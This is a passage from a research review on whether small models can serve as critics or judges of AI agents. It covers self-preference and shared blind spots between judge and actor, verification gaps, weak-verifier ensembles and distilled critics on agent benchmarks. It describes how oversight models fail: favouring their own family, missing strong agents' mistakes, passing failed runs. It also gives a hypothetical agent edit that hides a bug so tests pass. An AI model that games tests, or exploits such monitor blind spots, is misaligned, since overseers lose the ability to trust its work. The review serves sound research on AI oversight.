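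That pattern would explain the AWS result, but Lu and colleagues suggest that part of the pattern may have another cause. Qwen3 models already check their own work while solving (96% of outputs contain phrases like "let me check"), so a second check by the same model has fewer errors left to find. Older families did this in only 1–2% of outputs and gained more from self-checking. Claude Sonnet 4 may or may not resemble Qwen3 in this respect.

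Using a different company's model does not guarantee independence either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. The simplest version of the measure has the form of Cohen's kappa, but it counts two models as agreeing on a question when both are right or both are wrong, and it calculates chance agreement from their accuracies alone. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions by chance, so if they agree on 91%, halfway between chance and full agreement, the measure is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is. All nine judges in the experiment gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge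 accepted 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions, against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that holds for agents, a small open critic would share fewer blind spots with a frontier actor than a frontier critic from another company would, an advantage unrelated to how well it judges in general. In the same data, however, small judges favoured models similar to themselves more strongly than large judges did.

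### Does a critic favour its own model?

Self-preference, a separate problem from shared errors, is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere, perhaps because text it could have written seems more natural to it. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found it in GPT judges and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a predecessor of the AWS actor. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that process images as well as text, and found self-preference in all of them and some favouritism among models built on Qwen. Such figures are hard to interpret because a judge's own family may really have written the better answers. Much of the recent work that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews tries to separate bias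 from real differences in quality.

These judges were mostly rating prose, whereas the critic on τ-bench mainly reviews tool calls. A call to `cancel_reservation` with the right booking number looks the same whichever model writes it, so a preference for familiar style should have little effect there, though it could still act through the actor's messages in the conversation. On UserBench, the recommendation itself also shows little style, since it is little more than the name of an option.

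In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, for a related bias. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it was in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In a coding test, the AUROC of a model's ratings of its own patches fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote the patch and the rating in one response. Explicitly telling the model that it was the author had little effect. The AWS critic read each proposed action in a new prompt, as part of the user's message, so this bias probably explains none of Claude's poor performance.

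There is little direct evidence on whether judges favour agents from their own model family, but what exists suggests they don't. Pisupati and colleagues had open-weight GPT and Qwen judges review the steps of agents from both families on τ-bench retail, and no judge flagged its own family's steps significantly less often. This is a rough test, because the agents may have made different numbers of errors, which would also affect how often judges flagged them. Human annotators reviewed only what a judge had flagged, so the data can't show whether judges overlook more errors by agents from their own family.

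Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, checked for favouritism in a benchmark of 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Their standard judge is GPT-5.4 Mini, an OpenAI model, which decides after a run whether the agent completed the task. Two of the agents were OpenAI models as well, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, score the same runs again:

| Agent | Input | Passed by GPT-5.4 Mini | Passed by Gemini 3 Flash |
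|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | screenshots | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | screenshots and interface data | 37.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | screenshots | 15.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | screenshots and interface data | 33.6% | 34.4% |

The outside judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was more lenient in every row, by 3 points on average. If GPT-5.4 Mini had been inflating the scores of OpenAI agents, it should have been the more lenient judge. On runs by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash was stricter, passing 35.2% against GPT-5.4 Mini's 39.1%, so it doesn't seem to be more lenient in general.

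Jang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 128 of its own runs. It was stricter than the human annotators, passing 30.5% of the runs while they passed 35.2%. Its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.77 for GPT-5.4 Mini. This is compatible with shared errors, because a judge can be too strict overall and still approve the particular failures it doesn't recognize. It is equally compatible with Opus being a mediocre judge of any model's runs, and the full-size GPT-5.4, from another company, did much worse at 0.51.

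Shared errors seem the most plausible way that being the same model as the actor could have hurt the Claude critic, and favouritism the least plausible, but the AWS study directly supports neither. The critic's prompt may also have hurt its performance. Jiang and colleagues tested a version in which Claude Sonnet 4 reviews its own proposals using worked examples, at the same points in the conversation and with one chance to revise. It averaged 0.6131 on τ-bench and 0.3619 on UserBench, slightly better than Claude as a separate critic with instructions only. The 1.9-point difference on UserBench could be due to chance, but it is larger than Qwen3-4B's 1.3-point lead over the Claude critic on that benchmark, so a better prompt for Claude might eliminate that lead.

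### How to separate the explanations

Jiang and colleagues did not publish how often each critic objected, though they could count this from their existing runs. The counts would help explain why the success rate with Claude stayed roughly where it was without a critic. A critic that shares the actor's blind spots should approve almost everything and so barely change the success rate, but a critic that objects often and spoils as many runs as it rescues would produce the same result.

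A fuller experiment would cross actors with critics. Take two actors from different companies, A and B, and use each model as a critic of both. Writing S(A, B) for the success rate of actor A with critic B, the quantity of interest is

D = [S(A, A) − S(A, B)] − [S(B, A) − S(B, B)]

D is zero if A is simply a worse critic than B, because A then trails by the same amount with both actors. D is negative if models are particularly bad at checking themselves. The AWS study gives only the first bracket, with Claude Sonnet 4 as A and a Qwen3 model as B. To separate the effects of size and source as well, the critics should include a large open-weight model, a small proprietary model and a large proprietary model that is neither of the actors. The proprietary models should be current, since Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025.

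The obstacle is sample size. D is a difference between two differences, so its standard error would be about 3.6 points with as many runs as the AWS study made on τ-bench. Detecting an effect of 4 points with 80% probability would take six or seven times as many tasks.

Researchers could save resources by collecting a few thousand proposed actions from several actors, having people label them, and showing the same actions to every critic without letting any run continue. They could then count each critic's misses and false alarms separately for each actor. If Claude, as a critic, approves a larger share of Claude's wrong actions than of equally obvious wrong actions by other actors, the researchers could have a different model reword the surrounding messages and ask Claude again. It was responding to familiar style if it now objects, but probably shares the actor's mistake if it still approves.

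## Whether judging an action takes less capability than choosing it

Jiang and colleagues explained the strong showing of their small critics with an argument that is common well beyond agents. It runs in four steps:

1. Checking an action is easier than producing it.
2. So checking takes a less capable model.
3. So a small model already comes close to the ceiling of the critic's job, meaning what a perfect critic would achieve.
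4. So a larger critic adds little.

According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), several popular methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, such as sampling many answers and keeping the one a verifier ranks highest. Whether judging an action takes less capability than choosing it depends a good deal on what the critic has to check.

In the airline example, the critic compares a booking date with a written 24-hour rule, which a small model can do. But the actor needed only the same comparison to decide against cancelling, so judging the action was no easier than choosing it.

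Suppose a program that emails receipts crashes whenever a booking has no price, and a coding agent adds a line that skips such bookings. The crash stops and the tests pass. But if the prices are missing because another part of the program loses them when customers pay by voucher, the edit only hides the fault, and those customers get no receipt. To notice this, a critic has to trace where the price should have come from. The actor needed the same investigation to choose the right edit, so judging the edit takes almost as much capability as choosing it.

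### What the generation–verification gap measures

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a quantity. For a generator f and a verifier g, the generation–verification gap is the rise in f's average score when g's judgements decide which outputs to keep:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the expected score of the generator f's outputs, û_g(x, y) is the verifier's rating of output y for prompt x, and w turns that rating into a weight. The reweighted generator f[w(û_g)] produces y with probability proportional to f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)). In the simplest case, w is 1 for outputs the verifier accepts and 0 for the rest, so reweighting discards the outputs it rejects.

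Suppose an actor proposes the right action for a request 80% of the time, and a critic correctly judges 70% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, the critic passes 56 right ones and 6 wrong ones. About 90% of the actions it passes are right, so the gap is about 10 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room for improvement. Here that room is 20 points, so the relative gap is about 0.5.

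The same critic objects to 38 proposals and is wrong about 24 of them. These mistakes do little harm if the actor can discard a proposal and sample another. They do more harm if the critic comments on a single proposal and the actor then abandons a correct plan. Any critic that passes right actions more often than wrong ones has a positive gap, so a critic with a positive gap beats chance but may still be far below the ceiling.

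### Easy to check, but not for a small model

Song and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Yi models answer school and competition mathematics problems, 128 times each, and judge the answers. They measured the gap as the gain in accuracy from using those verdicts to select among the answers. For the models with the least pre-training, such as Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every way of asking for a verdict, although these models solved some of the problems. When the researchers paired different models as generator and verifier, the gap grew with the verifier's capacity and shrank as the generator's capacity grew. They note that using a small model to check a larger one might save money but can't be relied on to give a positive gap.

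In Song and colleagues' sudoku experiment, checking a solution was much easier than solving the puzzle but still took a large model. The puzzles were 4 by 4, so checking a solution means looking for repeated numbers in 12 rows, columns and blocks. In computational complexity terms, solving sudoku in general is far harder than checking it. Yet Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained practically nothing from checking their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved the puzzle in only 8.8% of attempts, but filtering the attempts by its own verdicts raised that to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data included checked mathematics but not checked sudoku.

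On trivia questions, even checking an answer instead of producing one seemed to bring no benefit, because a model that doesn't know who won an election can't confirm the winner either. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% correctly, and its gap was below 0.3 points.

### What newer models changed

All the models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier and were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that Phi and Llama models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters generally verify better than they solve. Llama-2 had failed with 7 billion parameters, so the smallest models' failure was partly due to their age and training, as well as their size.

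In the 2024 experiments, the relative gap from self-checking grew with pre-training compute. Lu and colleagues measured small gains when strong reasoning models checked themselves, which seems to contradict that result, but they point out that the 2024 experiments used older model families. The results across families matter more for a critic that is separate from the actor. In those results, verifiers that were better at solving the problems also tended to judge more accurately, and this held for newer models too.

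The trivia result is also less general than it looked. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All of them could confirm a fact before they could produce it. With too little exposure a model could do neither, and with enough exposure most could do both, so the gap appeared at intermediate levels of exposure. This may explain part of the difference from the 2024 result, although the tests also differed. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a true or false candidate to judge, whereas Song and colleagues filtered a model's own answers.

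When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but kept confirming the old one too. A critic trained on a company's rules could have the same problem. If an airline shortened its cancellation window from 48 to 24 hours and retrained its critic, the critic might accept both. Putting the current policy in the critic's prompt should reduce that risk.

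### A verifier often solves the problem again

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a verdict reliable. Fourteen open-weight models and GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model from May 2024, each attempted about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged solutions to them. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

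On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. Their written reasoning suggests that this happens because they tend to work out their own answer and compare, so a correct solution looks wrong when their answer is wrong. On hard problems, 39% of the mistaken rejections contained an error of this kind. To the extent that a verifier works this way, checking a solution is no easier than producing one, because the verifier has to produce one to check it. A critic that had to find the real cause of the missing prices would be in the same position, and its typical mistake might well be to flag a good edit as wrong.

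The generator's strength, by contrast, barely changed how often verifiers accepted correct solutions, but they caught fewer of the wrong ones when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot because these models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, while weak models contradict themselves. Some of this drop may be due to the verifier and the stronger generator both being Qwen models, but the pattern held for nearly all the verifiers.

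As for the verifier's own ability to solve the problems, it was strongly related to its balanced accuracy overall, but the relation depended on difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, better solvers were hardly better verifiers. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%.
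- On easy problems, there was a steady rise and then a jump among the verifiers that solved more than about 90% of them.

A larger verifier adds little in some conditions. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that the difference narrowed on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators. In those conditions, filtering by either verifier raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points at most. On hard problems and with strong generators, the difference narrowed because both verifiers performed far below the best possible level. The four-step argument's conclusion was therefore true even though the step before it was false.

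This offers another reading of the AWS experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 was a strong actor, and none of the untrained critics raised its τ-bench average by much more than 5 points. If its remaining mistakes were hard for every critic to detect, small and large critics would get similar results even if one group were generally better at judging. But that wouldn't explain why Claude came last.

### Combining many weak verifiers

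If one small verifier falls short, several might not. Weaver, a method that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe, combines up to 33 open models and gives more weight to the accurate ones. The obstacle is that nobody knows which ones are accurate without labelled answers. Weaver estimates this from how often the verifiers agree. Let π be the share of candidate answers that are correct, aᵢ the probability that verifier i approves a correct answer, and bᵢ the probability that it approves a wrong one. If the verifiers err independently, then

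P(i and j both approve) = π·aᵢ·aⱼ + (1 − π)·bᵢ·bⱼ

The left side can be counted directly, and Weaver estimates π from a small labelled sample, 1% of the data. Each pair of verifiers adds an equation, and Weaver chooses the values of a and b that best fit all the equations. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each candidate is correct, and picks the most likely one.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. At least one answer was correct for 91.9% of the questions, which is the ceiling for any verifier choosing among the answers. Picking the first answer scored 68.4%. Picking with the reward model (a model trained to score answers) that ranks highest on a standard leaderboard scored 72.7%, and Weaver scored 87.7%. The reward model therefore achieved 18% of the possible improvement over picking the first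 answer, and Weaver achieved 82%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the "generation–verification gap" as the ceiling minus the score achieved, so a smaller gap is better in their paper.

These numbers suggest that one modest model is not yet near the ceiling, but that several together can get there. They are weaker evidence about size, because the verifiers had up to 72 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and no verifier above 8 billion, Weaver scored 70.0%, against 57.2% for a majority vote among the answers. Both the generator and the verifiers changed, so the drop from 87.7% can't be attributed to the verifiers. The study also didn't test a proprietary verifier. It compared Weaver with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, but o3-mini's 86.7% is its score for answering the questions itself.

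The most favourable result for small models came after training. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with only 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. On held-out questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. It had trained on other questions from the same test, so the result shows how small a verifier for one narrow job can be. Applying an airline's cancellation rules is perhaps such a job, unlike finding the causes of bugs in unfamiliar programs.

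### Critics from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a larger critic adds little. In its pipeline, one model drafts a solution, a critic writes comments on it, and a refiner revises it. Yang and colleagues varied the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at Qwen3-32B. The first two columns below give the difference between the best and worst of six sizes, in percentage points. The last column gives the average benefit of adding the smallest critic (0.6 billion parameters) to a pipeline without one.

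| Task | Varying the critic | Varying the refiner | Adding the smallest critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 9.0 | 32.0 | about 10 |
| Summarizing news | 8.0 | 23.4 | about 5 |
| Logic puzzles | 3.9 | 13.4 | about 8 |
| Speeding up programs | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9 to 11 |

The order was the same on a fifth task, writing a missing sentence in a story, which uses a different scale. It was also the same for a second family of models, Gemma 3.

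Yang and colleagues conclude that performance is "highly insensitive" to the critic's size, and it is, compared with its sensitivity to the refiner's size. But when the task was planning meetings, changing the critic's size made about as much difference as adding the smallest critic to a system with none, and in summarizing it made more. The speed-up result fits their conclusion better. Success rates with the six critics spread over 4 points, which could be luck, since the standard error of a success rate on 500 programs is at most 2.2 points.

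They consider that the effect may be small because critiques from small and large critics hardly differ in quality, or because the refiner fails to use what the better critiques contain. To find out, they scored samples of critiques by hand from 1 to 5, where 3 or above meant that the critique did not mislead. On the logic puzzles, 70% of the largest critic's critiques and 64% of the smallest critic's scored at least 3. This supports the first explanation, but the standard is lenient, since a critique that finds only one of two errors still passes. In one meeting plan, both critics noticed that a meeting lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75, but only the larger one noticed that another meeting began before the person was available. Larger critics differed from small ones mainly in finding such additional errors.

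The remaining explanation is the refiner, which must be failing to use some of the advice if larger critics find more errors and the final plans improve only a little. The weakest refiner clearly did this. In 50 cases where it made a solution worse, 41 of the critiques were not misleading, and it typically broke parts that had been correct. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32-billion-parameter refiner ignored. A strong refiner can therefore hide a critic's mistakes, which would also make the differences between critics look smaller.

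If the small and large models' critiques are nearly equal in quality, a small critic is good enough for similar checks on agent actions. If the refiner is the bottleneck, the larger critic's extra findings could still be valuable when its verdict alone blocks an action, or when the actor is better at using advice. Studies discussed later, in which the critic is given the correct answer, help distinguish these two explanations.

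The largest critic in this study had 32 billion parameters, which this report still counts as small, so the results can't show that a frontier model would add little. Yang and colleagues also caution that they tested a single round of revision, without the tools and memory that agents have. In the AWS experiment, which did involve agents, success generally rose with the size of the Qwen3 critic.

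### The same models as actors and as judges

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether judging an agent's action is easier than choosing one. The researchers had six models do both in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Jev, the decision model from the earlier comparison of judges, completed 71% of the tasks with two independent goals, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, but only 15% of those with a fixed order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. In situations like standing at the table with a cold mug, Jev gave a 64% probability to putting the object down at once and 15% to working towards the missing step. When the researchers removed the table from the goal, the probability of working towards the missing step rose to 78%, so Jev could identify that step but gave more probability to the easier one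 when the goal included the table.

Jev judged actions better when it knew what happened next. Liu and colleagues asked Jev and five other models whether the first action in runs that later succeeded had helped. Jev's average score was 0.41 when it saw the run only up to that action and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The other five models' scores also rose. Seeing the whole run could have raised scores just by revealing that the task succeeded, so the researchers also compared actions within the same run. When asked whether each action had helped, Jev scored actions that completed a subgoal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the task would succeed, its scores for the two kinds of action differed by only 0.05.

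Jev's judgements were good enough to help train another model. A 1.5-billion-parameter actor trained on outcomes alone completed 72.8% of tasks, while one also trained on Jev's scores of finished runs completed 82.9%. Jev completed 42.9% as an actor.

Checking an agent's action can be easier than choosing it, but much of the advantage comes from hindsight. A critic that must stop a cancellation before it happens has no hindsight, though it can still judge the action when a written rule decides the case, as with the booking date. To judge the code edit, the critic most needs to see the consequences, and some of them, such as the missing receipts, may not appear until after the run.

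A code critic also has to decide what would count as a proper fix. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* distinguishes applying a given criterion, which is judging, from writing the criterion, which is producing something from scratch. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to check solutions to 222 agent tasks. Each program had to accept every valid solution and reject invalid ones. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 on a normalized version of balanced accuracy, so capability made a large difference, and even the best model was well short of perfect. The programs were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones, and most of the mistaken rejections the researchers analysed came from programs that accepted no tested solution. Testing didn't always help, because models sometimes tried their programs on solutions built on the same mistaken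 assumptions.

The effect of the generator's strength seems to carry over from mathematics to agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 15 automatic judges of agents' runs and found that they separated successes from failures less well when the agent was stronger. The average correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' Youden's J was −0.76. The judges also passed 23–26% of failed runs on tasks that other agents had solved, compared with 12% on tasks that no other agent had solved. Part of that difference reflects the mix of benchmarks, but a failed attempt at a feasible task may also look more like a success.

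A small critic can match a large one at judging agents' runs and still make many mistakes. Subramanian tested judges on 292 finished runs by web agents. Decider 1.2, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters trained to make such decisions, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.921, statistically level with GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But no judge was good at detecting whether a run had caused unintended side effects. The models that write out their judgements had F1 scores between 27% and 34%, and the decision models between 6.5% and 35%. There were few such cases to test on, but the difficulty makes sense, because an actor needs to find only one way to complete a task, while a critic looking for side effects has to consider everything the run might have changed.

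## Small critics trained to give advice

Objecting to an action only requires detecting that something is wrong, but giving advice also requires at least a rough idea of what the actor should do instead. In the airline example the two are nearly the same, because if the ticket can't be cancelled, the agent should decline. In a large program, a critic can detect that a fix has failed without being able to locate the fault.

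Two studies trained small critics to give advice. In one, a critic with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o by a wide margin. In the other, the best small critics provided about a third of the benefit that Claude Opus 4.6 did. Much of the difference between these results seems to come from what the small critics learned in training and how much of the solution their advice contained.

### A critic that learned from the solutions

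*The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic for three simulated environments. In WebShop, the actor searches an online shop with over a million products for an item that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it types commands to carry out elementary-school science tasks, such as measuring the temperature of an unknown substance. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft by following recipes. The test set had 200 tasks each from WebShop and ScienceWorld, which give partial credit, and 100 from TextCraft, which doesn't.

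The actor and the critic both start as Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2024. At every step, the actor proposes five candidate actions. The critic comments on whether each one contributes to the task, whether the environment allows it and whether it is efficient. It then grades each action from "very poor" to "excellent" and suggests a revision. The actor reads the five reviews and writes the action it will take.

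GPT-4o wrote the training reviews from a prompt that included a correct solution to the task and an instruction not to mention it. The researchers kept only the reviews from runs in which the actor went on to succeed, about 32,000 in all. The small critic was trained to give this advice without seeing a solution. In the comparison below, the GPT-4o critic doesn't see the solutions either.

| Actor | Critic | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
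|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 13.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| Untrained | The actor itself | 1.5 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 10.2 |
| Untrained | GPT-4o | 17.8 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| Untrained | Trained Llama-3-8B | 56.8 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 76.1 | 32.9 | 46.0 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuned | The actor itself | 50.2 | 31.2 | 21.0 | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuned | GPT-4o | 55.7 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 54.0 |
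| Fine-tuned | Trained Llama-3-8B | 74.7 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 62.2 |

*The Lighthouse of Language* claims in its abstract that even a small critic "surpasses GPT-4 in feedback quality", and later gives the margin as 29.16%. The comparison was with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An untrained actor scored an average of 61.44 with the small critic's advice and 32.28 with GPT-4o's, so the margin is 29.16 points, and the score with the small critic was 90% higher. These scores don't directly measure how accurate the critics' judgements were.

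The small critic's lead over GPT-4o shrinks to 8.2 points when the actor has been fine-tuned on correct solutions. Most of that lead comes from WebShop, where GPT-4o's advice lowered the actor's score by 20 points while the small critic's advice changed it little. On TextCraft, GPT-4o was ahead by 2 tasks out of 100. Yang and colleagues report no error bars, but with the untrained actor the small critic leads by 39 points on WebShop and 35 on ScienceWorld, differences far too large to be chance on 200 tasks.

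Training made the difference, since the same Llama model made the actor slightly worse when used as a critic without training. But the critic learned how to do these particular kinds of task as well as how to criticize. In one training example from WebShop, the actor proposes a search for a shirt in size "XXL" costing "under 50". The review calls the search good and then gives a complete replacement, with "xx-large" and "price < 50.00", which the actor can copy. GPT-4o scored only 25.5 on WebShop when it acted alone, so it may have lacked the knowledge of this environment needed to give useful advice.

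The averages also suggest that much of the actor's performance came from the critic. An untrained actor with the trained critic scored 61.4, well above GPT-4o acting alone (45.5), and fine-tuning the actor raised the score by less than a point. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned actors struggle to use criticism. The gain may instead have been small because the critic's knowledge largely determined the result, whichever actor received it.

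Yang and colleagues describe 350 of their training tasks as sampled from ScienceWorld's test set. If that is accurate, the 200 tasks they used to compare the critics may include some of these training tasks. This would not affect the WebShop result.

This is good evidence that a small critic trained on solutions to similar tasks can beat a general model from 2024 in a narrow environment. GPT-4o might have done even better if trained on the same examples.

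### Distilling Claude Opus 4.6

Gandhi and colleagues worked mainly with a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to edit the project's code to pass hidden tests, which check that the reported problem is fixed and that features that worked before still work. The agents' weights stay fixed, and each agent has 150 steps and receives a critique after every 5 or 10.

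A critique first goes through the twelve kinds of error, which include repeating a step, misidentifying the problem, forgetting earlier findings and not checking the work enough. It then rates the run "on track", "needs correction" or "critical intervention required", and ends with one or two sentences of guidance. The prompt tells the critic to choose "on track" unless it has clear evidence of a problem, because unnecessary interventions make agents doubt their work and repeat steps. It also forbids the critic to suggest code changes or where in the code to look. After step 100, the prompt also reminds the critic to recommend submitting any finished work before the steps run out.

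To produce training data, the researchers ran two agents, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B, on 500 training tasks while Opus wrote a critique every five steps. The small critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce these critiques. The Hugging Face page for *Qwen3-4B-Critic-SFT*, one of the released critics, lists 6,447 resulting examples from the projects matplotlib, moto and sympy. Unlike Yang and colleagues, the researchers kept critiques from failed runs because they reasoned that success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

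The 4-billion-parameter critic then went through preference training, with Opus picking the best and the worst of every ten critiques by whether the guidance was correct and clear. The researchers kept a pair only if the better critique was both and the worse one failed on at least one count. Training then maximizes

log σ( β · [ log π(f₊|z)/π₀(f₊|z) − log π(f₋|z)/π₀(f₋|z) ] )

Here z is the run so far, f₊ and f₋ are the better and worse critiques, π is the probability the critic in training gives a critique, and π₀ is the probability the distilled critic gave it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the weight of the comparison with the distilled critic. The expression grows as the ratio π/π₀ for the better critique increases relative to the same ratio for the worse one. Neither training stage takes into account whether the agent solved the task.

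### About a third of Opus's benefit

These are the percentages of tasks each agent solved with the 4-billion-parameter critic at each stage of its training:

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | After distillation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
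| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 |

For GLM-4.7-Flash and o3-mini, the distilled 8-billion-parameter critic did slightly better, reaching 37.6% and 29.4%. Each agent gained between 5.6 and 16.0 points from its best small critic, and all of these gains are statistically significant. Small critics can therefore help much larger agents, including the proprietary o3-mini. However, each of the six agents solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a critic, and a strong agent would be a harder test.

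Opus, the small critic's teacher and a proprietary model from February 2026, helped both agents considerably more. With Opus as the critic, under the same instruction to stay high-level, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the tasks and Qwen3-Next 38.2%. The small critic raised Qwen3-32B's score by 5.6 points, 31% of the 18.0 points gained with Opus, and Qwen3-Next's by 6.2 points, 34% of the 18.2 gained with Opus. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.6-point gain runs from 2.8 to 8.4, so the small critic's share for Qwen3-32B could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half, even ignoring the uncertainty in Opus's gain.

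Every result with a small critic in the table is the better of two, one with a critique every 5 steps and one with a critique every 10. This choice favours the critics over the agent working alone. If both intervals were equally good and their results varied independently, it would add about 0.56 standard errors on average, or roughly 1 point here. The real bias is probably smaller, because the best critic for each of the six agents got its better result with the 5-step interval. If the intervals were equally good, the chance of the same one being better for all six would be only 1 in 32.

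The evidence that the advice works for other programming languages is weaker. In their introduction, Gandhi and colleagues claim gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven unseen languages in Multi-SWE-Bench, a multilingual version of the benchmark, but their results table and the text about it give a gain of 2.0 points on nine. Either way, the gain was smaller than on Python.

### Why advice favours strong models

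The small distilled critic learned to classify errors much better than it learned to give advice. Its classifications agreed well with Opus's, with an F1 of 0.74 overall and 0.91 for repeated steps. The researchers had a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade the advice in 132 sampled critiques. It rated 67% of Opus's advice as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. Another 53% of the small critic's advice was broadly correct but too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

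This makes sense because a critic doesn't need to understand the program to notice that an agent has run the same command three times, but it does need to understand the bug to tell the agent what to try instead. That takes much of the knowledge required to fix the bug. Preference training rewarded correct and clear guidance, and it improved on distillation for all six agents, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. But it could only select from critiques the small model could already write. If none of the ten critiques located the fault, training on the best of them could not teach the critic where it was.

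A weak critic can also do harm. With the untrained critic, GPT-OSS-120B solved 84 of the 500 tasks, down from 102. This drop of 3.6 percentage points could be luck, since its standard error is about 2.5 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. But 84 was the better result of the two intervals, which makes luck less likely.

Flaws in the untrained model's critiques plausibly explain the harm. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter critic advised CWM-32B, only 43% of its outputs had the required form, and 19% contained invented commands. It reported 354 errors, labeled 330 of them as inadequate checking, and usually advised the agent to run the test script. In one run, the agent received this advice although it had not written a test script. It then stopped correcting its own mistake and submitted a corrupted file. After distillation, 86% of the critic's outputs had the required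 form, and none contained invented commands.

Some of the benefit of training therefore comes from removing bad advice, which doesn't require a highly capable critic. The trained critic still had trouble when its first suggestion failed. In one run on Django, a web framework, it recognized that the agent was stuck but gave nearly the same guidance over 13 critiques, and the agent stopped acting on it. A critic with better programming skills might have suggested something else.

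### Where criticism becomes solving

Gandhi and colleagues also gave Opus a prompt that allowed detailed instructions, including code. Success rose from 26.8% to 40.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 38.2% to 48.0% for Qwen3-Next. By this comparison, the small critic's gain falls to about a fifth of Opus's, but the comparison is unfair because the small critic still had to keep its advice high-level.

To find out where the extra successes came from, the researchers examined 50 tasks with CWM-32B as the agent and counted the lines in each submitted patch (the agent's set of code changes) that it had copied word for word from Opus:

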